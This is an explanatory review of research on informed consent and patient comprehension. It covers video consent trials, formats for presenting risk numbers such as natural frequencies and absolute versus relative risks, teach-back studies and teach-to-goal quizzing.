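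The videos made no clear difference to whether people joined. With text alone, 58% consented, compared with 62% with the doctor video, 58% with the animation and 53% with the patient video. Chance could explain these differences. The videos did not improve comprehension either. Between 84% and 87% of each group scored at least five out of seven on a short test.

However, the researchers tested only people who had consented, and 884 of them completed the test. The other 42% of the original participants declined or dropped out and have no scores, which weakens the comparison between the groups. If a video made the burdens of a study vivid, some people might understand them for the first time and decline, and their improved understanding would be missing from the results. A video that bored already confused people into closing the page would raise the average score of those who remained, even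 if nobody had learned anything. Random assignment made the four groups alike at the start, but it cannot guarantee that the people who consented in each group were alike.

The test also left little room for improvement, since 87% of the people given only text passed. The questions covered topics such as confidentiality and the right to withdraw, and the study was minimally invasive. Gouda and colleagues reasonably suggest that shorter videos, or videos about a complicated treatment such as gene therapy, might help more.

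One result may reflect an effect on trust. Among Black participants, 72% consented after the doctor's video, compared with 53% after text alone. The video's presenter was from a minority group. These samples were small (79 and 64 people), and the trial found no reliable evidence that the videos worked differently for people of different races. If the effect is real, the choice of presenter can change how many people consent, so a rise in consent would not show that people had understood more.

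In a trial in Zimbabwe, *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing scores by testing everyone straight after they received the information. The 921 participants, aged 18 to 24, were deciding whether to take part in a health survey that included an HIV test. Some households watched a 7-to-12-minute video. In the others, a researcher went through a two- or three-page information sheet, usually by reading it aloud. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the video was worse than the sheet by more than a margin set in advance, 1.98 points on a 30-point test.

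Both groups averaged 25.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extended about half a point in either direction, so the trial rules out all but a small effect. The consent process took 11.8 minutes with the video and 4.3 minutes with the sheet. People in both groups could stop and ask questions, which Mwaturura and colleagues think may explain why the scores were so similar. If so, the trial shows that the video is as good as the sheet when a researcher is present, but not how well either would work alone.

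In interviews from the same trial, people who saw the video said it convinced them the study was genuine, because they recognized the places and could see what would happen. They were also more likely to mention the finger prick for the blood sample, which the video showed and the sheet only described. Both groups complained that there was too much information.

Afolabi, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*, tested a much shorter, 90-second video in the style of TikTok with 435 Americans aged 13 to 24. It described a hypothetical study of a program to help people stop vaping. Overall comprehension was again about the same, at 8.8 out of 11 with the video and 8.6 with a written form. More of the video group knew about two of the risks, that they might lose some privacy (59% against 50% of the readers) and that some questions might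 make them uncomfortable (71% against 62%). More of the readers knew when they would have to fill in surveys (about 91% against 83%). With 11 comparisons, a few differences of this size could arise by chance, but it is plausible that people remember a warning better when they hear it and a schedule better when they read it.

In all three trials, presenting the information in a different medium barely changed average understanding. Gouda and colleagues cite a more favorable trial about donating samples to a biobank (a store of tissue for research), in which both a multimedia presentation and 13 interactive questions improved understanding. The questions helped whether a person or a computer presented them.

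### The same fact in five formats

Choices about treatment and screening also depend on numbers, which a writer can present in several ways that are all accurate. Breast screening provides a standard example. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version that the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage devised. It concerns the chance that a woman has breast cancer if her routine mammogram is positive, and the following descriptions all come from the same figures:

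| Format | Description |
|---|---|
| Absolute risk | Among women who attend screening, 1 in 100 has breast cancer. Among those with a positive mammogram, about 8 in 100 have it |
| Relative risk | A woman with a positive mammogram is nearly eight times as likely to have breast cancer as the average woman who attends |
| Conditional probabilities | 1% of the women have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive in 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it |
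| Natural frequencies | Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram |
| Icon array | A grid of 100 small figures representing women with a positive mammogram, 8 of them in a different color |

The relative risk sounds the most alarming but is the least informative by itself, because it omits the starting risk, or base rate. "Eight times as likely" could mean a rise from 1 in 100 to 8 in 100, or from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000.

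The conditional probabilities are enough to work out the answer, but the calculation is awkward. Women who have cancer and a positive result make up 80% of 1%, or 0.8% of the total. Women who have a positive result without cancer make up 9.6% of 99%, or about 9.5%. The chance of cancer after a positive result is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.5), or about 7.8%. A hurried reader can easily mistake the 80% for this chance and overestimate it about tenfold.

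With natural frequencies, the same calculation is 80 ÷ (80 + 950). The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add up the women with positive results and see how many of them have cancer.

Some writers call any statement such as "9 in 100" a natural frequency. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, keep the term for linked counts from a single group, as in the mammogram example, and call "9 in 100" a rate. Good evidence supports natural frequencies for one kind of problem, but people often cite that evidence in favor of rates in general.

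### Natural frequencies

In experiments with problems like the mammogram one, an average of 4% of people found the right answer when the problem used probabilities, and 24% did when it used natural frequencies. These figures come from a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Weber and colleagues found that many people who went wrong had converted the counts back into probabilities and then got the harder calculation wrong.

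People with relevant training do better. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved an average of 7% of problems written with probabilities and 45% of those written with natural frequencies, across four tasks. On one task, the proportion rose from 1% to 59%.

Natural frequencies also led to more right answers than a method some doctors learn, which expresses the strength of a test as a single number called a likelihood ratio. In the mammogram example the ratio is 80 ÷ 9.6, or about 8.3, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by it gives odds of 8.3 to 99. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* compared the two formats among 329 medical and psychology students. It found that 36% got the right answer with natural frequencies and 22% with odds and likelihood ratios.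 The advantage was smaller among students who had never seen such a problem before, and it was not apparent among the psychology students.

All these experiments test whether people can do a calculation, but patients seldom need to, because whoever writes a leaflet can do the sum and print "about 8 in 100". Benda and colleagues likewise recommend calculating for the reader in health information generally. Natural frequencies are most useful when nobody can do the sum in advance, or when a reader wants to see why a positive result is usually wrong even though the test detects 80% of cancers.

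### Percentages, rates and pictures

Much less is certain about the ordinary case, where a reader only has to understand one risk or compare two. Benda and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in which people had to identify, compare or calculate differences between probabilities. Their review is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a project led by Jessica Ancker that collected 316 articles comparing ways to present health numbers. They rated the evidence for a format as strong only if it included at least two consistent findings, at least one of high credibility and none of low credibility. Most of the evidence fell short, usually because too few studies had made the same comparison.

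Two results did reach that standard. People find it easier to calculate a difference from rates with the same denominator, such as 25 in 100 and 5 in 100, than from percentages or from "1 in 4" and "1 in 20". The "1 in" format is confusing because the larger number goes with the smaller risk. Adding a picture to the numbers also makes the calculation easier.

For other tasks, rates may have no advantage over percentages. In one large study of drug fact tables, people answered questions about differences better when the table used percentages. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomized trials with students and consumers in which neither the number format nor the choice of positive or negative wording affected understanding.

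It may matter more to say who the number refers to and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because readers have to guess what the 10% is a percentage of. The guide recommends saying that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. It treats "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes" as equally acceptable, so its criticism does not apply to percentages in general.

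Most trials of format compare versions that all include the risk figure, but in decision-aid trials some comparison groups were given no figure. This probably explains why the effects of format look modest next to those of decision aids, which nearly doubled accurate risk perception.

Icon arrays are popular in decision aids. They show the 8 women with cancer and the 92 without it at once, which makes the second group harder to forget. But trials of icon arrays have had inconsistent results. Benda and colleagues describe two studies by the same team. In one, people answered questions about a drug's effects better with icon arrays than with rates in a table or in text. In the other, people did better with the table than with either of the other formats. In a third study, people recognized more often that a drug reduced the risk of disease when they were shown icon arrays than when they were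 shown percentages alone, but bar charts worked about as well.

Interactive and animated graphics have no better support. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary from the same project, reaches the conclusion in its title. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* found mixed results for problems like the mammogram one.

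What a picture leaves out can matter more than its style. If 10 in 100 people have a side effect with one drug and 4 in 100 with another, a picture can show all 200 people or only the 14 affected. The smaller picture is tidier but omits the 186 people who did not have the side effect. Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that people calculate the difference less accurately from pictures that show only the people affected. There is stronger evidence that these pictures make a treatment seem more effective.

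### Absolute and relative risks

Relative risks have a similar effect. In their review *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that relative differences have more influence than absolute ones on what people feel and intend to do. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) describe two older experiments in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*. In the first, 57% of patients said they would choose a medicine when they read its benefit as a relative risk, and 15% when they read it as an absolute one. In the second, 94% of doctors and 90% of patients agreed that a new drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths. When they saw the same result as a reduction of two percentage points, 68% of doctors and 67% of patients agreed.

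Farmer and colleagues tested what readers of a real news story take away from each format. With the BBC, they produced two versions of an article about a study that linked eating mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version gave the rates of the condition, which were about 9 in 100 among people who ate more than two portions a week and 19 in 100 among those who ate less than one. The other said only that eating mushrooms lowered the chances by 50% (the exact figure is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%). Visitors to the website saw one version at random, and 1,093 of them completed a survey linked from the end of the article.

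Of the people who had read only "50%", 189 had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their typical (median) error in estimating the risk for people who ate few mushrooms was 11 percentage points, when the true figure was 19%. 97% of them got the risks wrong, and 30 gave figures that implied mushrooms *increased* the risk. Readers who had seen the absolute risks and had to recall them had a typical error of zero.

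This comparison is not quite fair, because one group had to remember a number and the other had to guess it. It still shows how badly people guess, even in a group where four in five had a university degree. The median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the truth only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, which doesn't help an individual deciding about a treatment.

Giving people the base rate alongside the relative risk does not solve the problem, because many can't combine the two. In the older experiment on choosing a medicine, only 28% of patients who had both figures could identify the absolute benefit. Professionals also struggle with this. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* describes a scenario in which 4 in 100 patients with gum disease lose several teeth without treatment. A treatment that cuts this risk by 25% spares one patient in 100, and adding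 antibiotics, which brings the reduction to 50%, spares two. Many dentists who saw percentages thought the answers were 25 and 50. Most who saw absolute numbers were wrong too, although slightly more of them understood the benefit than those who saw percentages.

Relative risks have some uses. In the first part of their review, Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that people pick the better of two treatments more reliably when they see relative reductions. "Cuts the risk by 50%" and "cuts the risk by 25%" are easy to rank, and the ranking is correct if the base rate is the same for both treatments. Farmer and colleagues add that a relative risk may suit a danger that is rare, severe and easy to avoid, as with wearing a seatbelt.

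A patient asked to consent, though, usually has to decide whether a benefit is worth the drawbacks, and that depends more on the benefit's size than on its rank. The government booklet in the Australian bowel screening trial gave only the relative risk, from which readers cannot work out the absolute risks. If it had given both absolute risks, they could have worked out the relative one.

The BBC's readers rated the two versions about equally for interest and ease of understanding, although journalists sometimes defend relative risks as simpler or more interesting. But people who had read "50%" found the article less easy to understand if they had to estimate the absolute risks before rating it. Farmer and colleagues think the question made them doubt whether they had understood the article.

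## Does asking patients to explain it back improve understanding?

Like the BBC's survey question, teach-back can show people that they have understood less than they thought, but with teach-back someone who knows the answer is still in the room. It probably raises understanding, but in the best trial with surgical patients the gain was only about three points out of 100. Much of the more impressive evidence comes from education programs that did much more than ask patients to explain things back.

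### Why it might work

Teach-back can reveal mistakes patients don't know they have made, such as the knee patient's belief that he would recover in a couple of weeks. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) cites a study of discharge instructions in which most participants poorly understood at least one part, and most of those people were unaware of it. The paper recommends opening with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient does not feel stigmatized. Patients who feel tested may say as little as possible, which keeps their errors hidden.

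Explaining also makes the patient retrieve the facts from memory. In experiments, students who practice recalling a text usually remember it longer than students who spend the same time rereading it. If the same is true for patients, explaining back would help even if the surgeon never corrected anything.

Teach-back may work simply because it takes longer. The patient hears the main points two or three times, and might learn just as much if the surgeon just repeated them.

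How to copy teach-back depends on whether patients benefit from having their errors corrected, from recalling the information, or from hearing it again. Correcting errors requires a listener who knows the right answers. Patients could practice recall by explaining the information to a voice recorder, and they can hear it again without saying anything.

A trial with four groups could help separate the effects of repetition, retrieval and correction. All four would hear the same explanation. One group would get nothing more, one would hear the main points again for as long as teach-back takes, one would explain the points back without being corrected, and one would have full teach-back. If hearing the points again worked as well as full teach-back, repetition would be enough. If the uncorrected group remembered more after a few weeks than the group that only listened again, retrieval would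 be adding something. To test whether corrections have to fit the patient's own mistakes, the researchers could give some patients the corrections that another patient had needed.

No trial in the main reviews appears to have done all this. In research consent, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions and put extended discussions and quizzes with feedback into separate categories. But comparing trials across these categories can't settle the question, because their participants, information and tests also differ.

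*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* tested the method on consent to gallbladder removal. In the comparison group, the clinician ended the talk by inviting questions, answering them and asking for consent. In the teach-back group, the clinician asked participants to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words, went over the key points, corrected specific errors and checked again. The teach-back group averaged about 8.4 correct answers, against 7.4 in the comparison group, and reported slightly more trust. But their talks lasted about two and a half minutes longer and included a second pass through the key points, so any of the three explanations could account for the higher scores. Some participants had already had their gallbladder removed, so for them at least the decision was hypothetical.

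### Consent to surgery at seven veterans' hospitals

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a much larger trial, with 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. The patients were waiting for hip replacement, gallbladder removal, prostate removal or carotid endarterectomy (clearing a narrowed artery in the neck), according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *benefits of repeat back protocols within a computer based informed consent program*.

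The hospitals already used a computer program to take clinicians and patients through consent. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to the standard program or to a version with a "repeat back" module, in which patients recounted what they had heard. Afterwards, all the patients answered a questionnaire about their own operation.

Patients who repeated the information back scored 71.4% on average, and those who did not scored 68.2%. Chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 100. The gap was largest among carotid patients, at 5.7 points (73.4% against 67.7%). One of the four subgroups will always show the largest gap, partly by luck, so this result is not strong evidence that the method works better for carotid patients than for hip patients.

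Clinicians spent an extra 2.6 minutes per patient on the module and were neutral or slightly favorable about it. Patients in the two groups rated the quality of their decision-making about the same.

Teach-back's gain of 3.2 points closes about 10% of the gap to a perfect score, whereas the average decision aid closes about 27%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to teach-back, because every veteran had a structured discussion of the operation, while some people in the decision-aid trials' comparison groups received no relevant information. Still, patients who had just explained back what they had heard got nearly 29% of the test wrong.

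This is odd if clinicians kept going until each patient had everything right. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues), a further analysis of the trial, describes repeat-back as asking patients to restate "key elements" of the consent, so the questionnaire may have covered other points. Clinicians may also have accepted vague answers, or patients may have forgotten some of what they had said correctly a few minutes earlier.

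### "Effective in 19 of 20 studies"

Talevski and colleagues reach a much more favorable conclusion. They reviewed 20 studies published up to July 2019 and report that teach-back was effective in 19. Nine of the 20 were randomized trials. They rated four studies as strong, nine as moderate and seven as weak.

The 19 out of 20 is a vote count, and the votes are about very different things. By a generous count, nine of the studies report what people knew or understood. The rest measured outcomes such as anxiety, satisfaction, inhaler technique or how often patients returned to hospital. Even among the four strong studies, only one tested whether people had understood the instructions they had just received. The other three examined:

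- the happiness of 50 women with breast cancer, after 8 to 11 sessions of an hour and a half to two hours each;
- how well kidney transplant patients managed their own care, after five one-hour sessions;
- the general health literacy of nursing home residents, in a six-month program that included a monthly knowledge contest with prizes.

The women with breast cancer had at least 12 hours of a researcher's attention, so it is hard to attribute anything they gained to explaining things back.

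The remaining strong study, by Griffey and colleagues, tested 408 people with low health literacy who were leaving an emergency department. Those who had explained their instructions back understood more than the others about their medicines, self-care and follow-up, but no more about their diagnosis, tests or treatment. A patient deciding whether to accept a treatment needs to understand these last three at least as much as the first three.

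Some of the successes are also doubtful. Morony and colleagues studied 637 people who called a telephone health service. Talevski and colleagues treat the results as improvements, although neither of the two main differences was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for both). In a study of diabetes education by Kandula and colleagues, the main outcome was how much patients retained. Teach-back improved recall straight away but made no difference two weeks later. Talevski and colleagues must have counted that study either as the single exception or as a success despite its failure on the main outcome.

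Even if teach-back always worked, 19 successes out of 20 would be surprising. Researchers usually aim to give a trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. Twenty such trials would produce 16 successes on average, and 19 or more only about 7% of the time. Thirteen of these studies had fewer than 100 participants, so many probably had less than an 80% chance. The effects may have been very large, but it is also likely that some disappointing studies were never published or that the standard for success was loose. Talevski and colleagues searched only for published work and acknowledge the risk.

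Another problem is that 11 of the 20 studies measured their outcomes immediately. Teach-back by definition continues until the patient can give the right answer, so a test of the same facts a moment later mostly shows that the clinician completed the teach-back. In a study of inhaler use by Press and colleagues, 86% of 42 patients had the technique right after one round and all of them did after two. This shows that a second round can correct errors left by the first, but not how many patients would still have had the technique right at home.

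### What the other reviews add

Other reviewers have been more cautious. *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence and self-management*, a 2016 review of chronic disease education, includes 12 studies that were too different to pool. Four found better knowledge of the disease, but there was little evidence about how long the improvement lasted. *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education* (2019) suggests only that teach-back may help reinforce what patients learn.

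*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 18 studies. Thirteen concerned heart failure, and five of the 18 were randomized trials. The studies scored 70% to 100% on a ten-item quality checklist, with the lowest marks for describing how staff delivered teach-back and how they had prepared for it. Knowledge improved fairly consistently, but a scoping review maps existing research and does not estimate the size of an effect. A 2026 conference abstract, *Patient Education and Counseling Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth*, also reports better knowledge, from mostly small studies with brief follow-up.

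A pooled analysis of randomized trials is better evidence than a tally, and the newest one is less favorable. Vick and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis covered adult patients and their caregivers. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found no consistent effect on knowledge. People did become more confident in managing their health and kept to some healthy behaviors better, though the certainty of this evidence was low to very low.

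The meta-analysis found an inconsistent effect, which is different from no effect. Its trials varied a great deal, and averaging a good program with a poorly implemented one can hide the good one's benefit. But the result undercuts the claim that teach-back reliably raises knowledge wherever clinicians use it, which is how a reader might interpret "19 of 20".

### Separating teach-back from the rest of the package

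Most researchers have tested teach-back as one part of a larger program. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 parents and other caregivers of children. The most convincing benefit was more accurate dosing of medicine, for which they rate the evidence as moderate. But parents in one trial also received plain-language explanations, a simplified handout and a dosing syringe, and parents in another also received instructions with pictures and a demonstration. A good syringe may prevent dosing errors regardless of how well a parent can explain the instructions.

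Talevski and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out complicated programs unless they could extract the effect of teach-back alone. They also argue that teach-back must be adding something, because reviews of patient education without it have had inconclusive or negative results. This argument is suggestive at best, since those reviews covered different patients and outcomes. Many of the programs they kept also still had several parts. Nine studies involved more than one session, and five used brochures or other written material.

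The more useful studies gave both groups much the same information and asked only one group to explain it back:

| Study | People | Result with teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to surgery, veterans' hospitals (randomized) | 575 | 71.4% on a comprehension test, against 68.2% |
| Griffey, leaving an emergency department (randomized) | 408 | Better on medicines, self-care and follow-up, no better on diagnosis, tests or treatment |
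| Slater, leaving an emergency department (not randomized) | 209 | 82.1% of instructions recalled, against 70.0% |
| Kandula, diabetes education videos (not randomized) | 171 | Better recall at once, no difference after two weeks |
| Chen, children's toothpaste (randomized) | 85 | No significant difference in putting the right amount on the brush |

The largest difference, 12 points, comes from a study by Slater and colleagues that Talevski and colleagues rated as weak. In the randomized trials, the benefit was small, inconsistent or undetectable. The toothpaste trial best isolates the effect of adding teach-back, because both groups received the same counseling with visual aids. But the trial was small, and the right amount of toothpaste is easy to understand from a picture, so it provides little evidence about decisions with several options and a list of possible complications.

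Newer work still tests teach-back as part of a package. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* compares a teach-back nursing program with routine nursing after surgery for a torn aorta, with 105 patients in each group. Fifty-eight patients in the teach-back group fully mastered the material, compared with 42 in the routine group. The difference is worthwhile, but 45% of the teach-back group still did not fully master the material.

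Some studies may also underestimate teach-back because clinicians may not carry it out, even when they believe they do. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which junior doctors thought they used teach-back to check patients' understanding 60% of the time, but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Talevski and colleagues found no study that checked how faithfully staff followed the method, and only five of the 18 cardiovascular studies clearly described the training. A disappointing result could therefore mean that teach-back doesn't help much, or that many patients never had it.

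### How long the gains last

People with heart failure have to weigh themselves daily, limit salt and recognize when they are getting worse, so they need to remember for months what they learned. Rosa and colleagues describe a study by Awoke and colleagues in which patients knew more about heart failure seven days after a nurse-led teach-back program and still did at 90 days. Rosa and colleagues report p-values for these results (at most 0.001 at seven days and 0.032 at 90 days) but no scores. The evidence of a gain was therefore weaker at 90 days, but p-values can't show how much patients had forgotten. Rahmani and colleagues also found gains in knowledge that lasted three months.

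Seely and colleagues describe a heart-failure study in which the improvement was clear right after the teaching but shrank over time. The two findings are compatible, since a gain can fade and still be detectable at three months.

Much of the forgetting can happen within weeks. Voelliger and colleagues taught patients to check their own pulse and recognize the symptoms of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Immediately afterwards, 93% could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later, only 44.7% could, although 94.7% were still checking their pulse every day. Rosa and colleagues suggest that benefits last longer when someone reinforces the teaching after the patient goes home, which would make sense if repetition accounts for part of the effect.

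White and colleagues questioned 276 heart-failure patients in hospital and again about a week after they left. Those who had more teaching time retained significantly more. Sessions averaged 34 minutes and ranged from 15 minutes to two hours. The extra time may have helped, but session lengths were not assigned at random. Nurses may have spent longer with patients who were more interested or who were well enough to concentrate.

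One comparison provides tentative evidence that teach-back has a delayed advantage. Aghamohammadi and colleagues gave some heart-failure patients teach-back and others visual education. Immediately after training, both groups took their medicines more reliably than a comparison group. By six weeks, the teach-back group was taking them more reliably than either of the other groups. This is roughly the pattern to expect if recalling information strengthens memory, but patients can keep taking their medicines without remembering what they were told.

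Patients giving consent need to understand the complication rate when they decide, and perhaps until the operation, while they can still change their mind. Whether they can recite it three months later matters less. The fading gains are therefore a bigger problem for heart-failure education than for a surgeon who checks understanding just before asking for a signature. They matter more for consent when weeks pass between the conversation and the surgery.

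### Does it keep people out of hospital?

Some hospitals have reported large falls in readmissions after introducing programs that included teach-back. Rosa and colleagues describe two programs in which the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell, from 27.0% to 10.2% for heart failure patients and from 25.8% to 12.0% for heart bypass patients. Seely and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Oh and colleagues that found 45% fewer readmissions with teach-back, but warn of a high risk of selection bias.

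The results are much weaker outside these larger programs. White and colleagues found that patients who answered the teach-back questions correctly were no less likely to return within 30 days. Awoke and colleagues found no significant fall in readmissions, even though knowledge and self-care improved. In a randomized trial by another team led by Oh, unplanned use of health services in the first month was about the same with and without teach-back. At least one study, by Mesbahi and colleagues, did find fewer readmissions and better self-care at three months.

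The programs with the largest drops in readmissions also changed how hospitals planned discharge and followed up with patients, and most of the evidence for these programs comes from quality improvement projects without random assignment. Hospitals often start such projects when their readmission rate is unusually high, and a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall even without a project.

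Readmission is also a poor measure of understanding, because a patient who has learned that sudden weight gain can mean fluid buildup may rightly go back to hospital sooner.

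## What happens when people are tested and retaught until they pass?

In teach-back, the clinician decides when a patient has understood. Teach-to-goal instead requires a set score, which nearly everyone reaches, most by the second attempt. How much they understand at that point is less clear, because researchers usually ask the same questions each time.

### How the procedure works

Teach-to-goal comes mainly from medical research, where investigators use it to decide who may join a study. Quizzes during research consent had become commonplace by 2011, according to Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues (2011), in *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?*

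Rebecca Sudore, a physician in San Francisco, and her colleagues used the procedure with 204 people aged 50 or over, and reported the results in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006). The participants were joining a trial of advance directives, forms on which people record the treatment they would want near the end of life. Sudore describes the steps in UCSF's *Low literacy increases risk of death and misunderstanding of medical consent forms* (2006), a university news article:

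1. A native speaker of English or Spanish read the consent form aloud while the participant followed the text, and stopped often to ask whether they understood. The form had a sixth-grade reading level.
2. The participant answered seven true-or-false questions.
3. If they missed any, the researcher reread the relevant parts of the form.
4. The researcher asked the missed questions again.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 until the participant had got every question right or had gone through the process six times.

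*Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, a Kenyan study, let people pass with 8 right answers out of 10 but allowed them only two attempts.

Researchers usually exclude people who never pass. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* instead calls for consent from a surrogate, someone who can decide on the person's behalf. Exclusion makes sense in research, since the person can usually get ordinary care elsewhere. But a surgeon can't reasonably refuse to operate on a patient for failing a comprehension test. Anyone using teach-to-goal for decisions that somebody has to make needs another way to deal with failure.

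### How many people pass in each round

Two other studies report results by round. Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues (2017), in *“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants*, asked older people in jail (average age 59) nine questions. Wirshing, Wirshing and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Consent*, studied people with schizophrenia joining drug trials at a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles. The questionnaire varied by trial, and the published example has 31 scored questions. The researchers re-explained the missed points, then gave the whole questionnaire again.

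| | Sudore | Ahalt | Wirshing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 204 | 129 | 49 |
| Score needed | 7 out of 7 | 9 out of 9 | Every question right |
| Passed first time | 28% | 46% | 10% |
| Passed on the second attempt | 52% | 44% | 53% |
| Passed later | 18% | 7% | 37% |
| Never passed | 2% (after six attempts) | 3% (after three) | Not in the sample |

The 10% in the last column comes from subtraction. Wirshing and colleagues report that 26 people needed a second attempt and 18 needed three or more, which leaves five if no one was counted in both groups.

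First-time pass rates were low partly because passing required a perfect score. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get seven out of seven about 48% of the time, but 31 out of 31 only about 4% of the time. The people with schizophrenia had a median score of 80% on their first attempt, so most of them had understood a good deal. The three first-time rates are therefore a poor guide to which group found consent hardest.

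Even so, many people had missed something after a careful explanation in plain language. *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations* reports a similar result with open-ended questions. About 40% of participants could explain all eight key concepts on the first attempt, although the researchers had simplified the consent procedure.

Most people who failed the first test passed after one round of reteaching. In Sudore's study, about 72% of those people passed on the second attempt. In the jail study, 57 of 70 did, and nine of the remaining 13 passed on the third. If each round takes staff about the same amount of time, a second round is clearly worthwhile, but a fourth or fifth helps only a handful of people.

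### Who needed more rounds, and who never passed

About four people in Sudore's study and four in the jail study never passed. Sudore later told a workshop that everyone in her study had passed within three rounds, as reported in the Institute of Medicine's *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015), but the original paper gives the final pass rate as 98%. The four people in jail had listened to a form written at a fifth-grade level, with no time limit, and were otherwise ready to sign it, so an ordinary consent process would have enrolled them.

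Ahalt and colleagues point out that excluding such people may leave conditions like dementia underrepresented in the research, which is a problem because a study of older people in jail ought to learn about dementia. They suggest surrogate consent for studies in which a substantial proportion of people can't pass.

Wirshing and colleagues could not measure how many people with schizophrenia would fail, because they used the records of patients who had already entered the trials, and the procedure excluded anyone who could not answer the critical questions. The doctors had also not approached patients who were too ill to consent. The results show that many people with schizophrenia can reach a perfect score, sometimes after several attempts. This matters because researchers might otherwise assume from the diagnosis alone that they can't. The team conclude that many patients, but not necessarily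 all, can understand consent information.

In Sudore's study, people with lower literacy and black participants tended to need more rounds, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Everyone whose native language was neither English nor Spanish needed more than one round, but language was no longer a significant factor after adjustment. Sudore suggests that distrust of medical research might explain the racial difference, and mentions the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld syphilis treatment from black men for 40 years. If she is right, some people who gave "wrong" answers may have understood the statements but not believed them. For example, someone who doesn't believe that leaving the study won't affect their care may mark that statement false. Rereading the paragraph to them would teach them which answer the researcher wants without giving them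 a reason to believe it.

A better first explanation may reduce the need for reteaching. Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues (2002), in *Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country*, required people in Haiti to score at least 12 out of 15 on an oral exam before joining a study of HIV transmission. Of 15 people who met once with a physician, three passed. Mantell, covering the research for the news site SciDev.Net, reports that 80% passed when a Haitian social worker explained the study in more depth and used visual props.

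The first figure is based on only three passes out of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even 48% is far below the 80% who passed after the fuller explanation. The comparison can't show whether the longer explanation, the props or the social worker made the difference. It also doesn't show how many people would have passed after being retaught, because it compares two ways of explaining the study, not successive rounds of teaching.

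### Why two reviews seem to disagree

Pass rates by round don't show how much more people understand than they would with ordinary consent. That takes a comparison group, and two reviews of such trials appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) found that conversations with teach-back or "test/feedback" (a test followed by further explanation) improved understanding in all three trials, and interactive digital tools did so in 11 of 13. A 2013 review by Nishimura and colleagues found a significant improvement for 33% of test/feedback interventions, compared with 50% for extended discussions and 41% for rewritten consent forms.

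The 33% is one success in three interventions, so the apparent conflict is between three successes out of three and one out of three. If the four successes were spread at random across the six interventions, a split this uneven would happen about 40% of the time.

The six interventions were also quite different. One of Glaser's three appears to be the veterans' hospital trial, since it took the same extra 2.6 minutes, and is listed that way here:

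| Review | People | What happened | Average score without and with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura | 24 people with mental illness (Eyler 2004) | Staff asked questions during the explanation and immediately gave the answers | 57% and 68%, not significant |
| Nishimura | 32 people with mental illness (Eyler 2004) | As above, but the participant answered first | 57% and 67%, not significant |
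| Nishimura | 100 elderly volunteers (Taub 1983) | Anyone who missed a question repeated the quiz, up to three times | 69% and 89%, significant |
| Glaser | 575 veterans awaiting surgery | Patients repeated back what they had heard | 68.2% and 71.4%, significant |
| Glaser | Patients having spine injections | Patients explained the key points back to the doctor | Significant improvement |
| Glaser | Patients preparing for a procedure | Patients took a test, got a corrected copy and discussed it with a nurse by telephone | Significant improvement |

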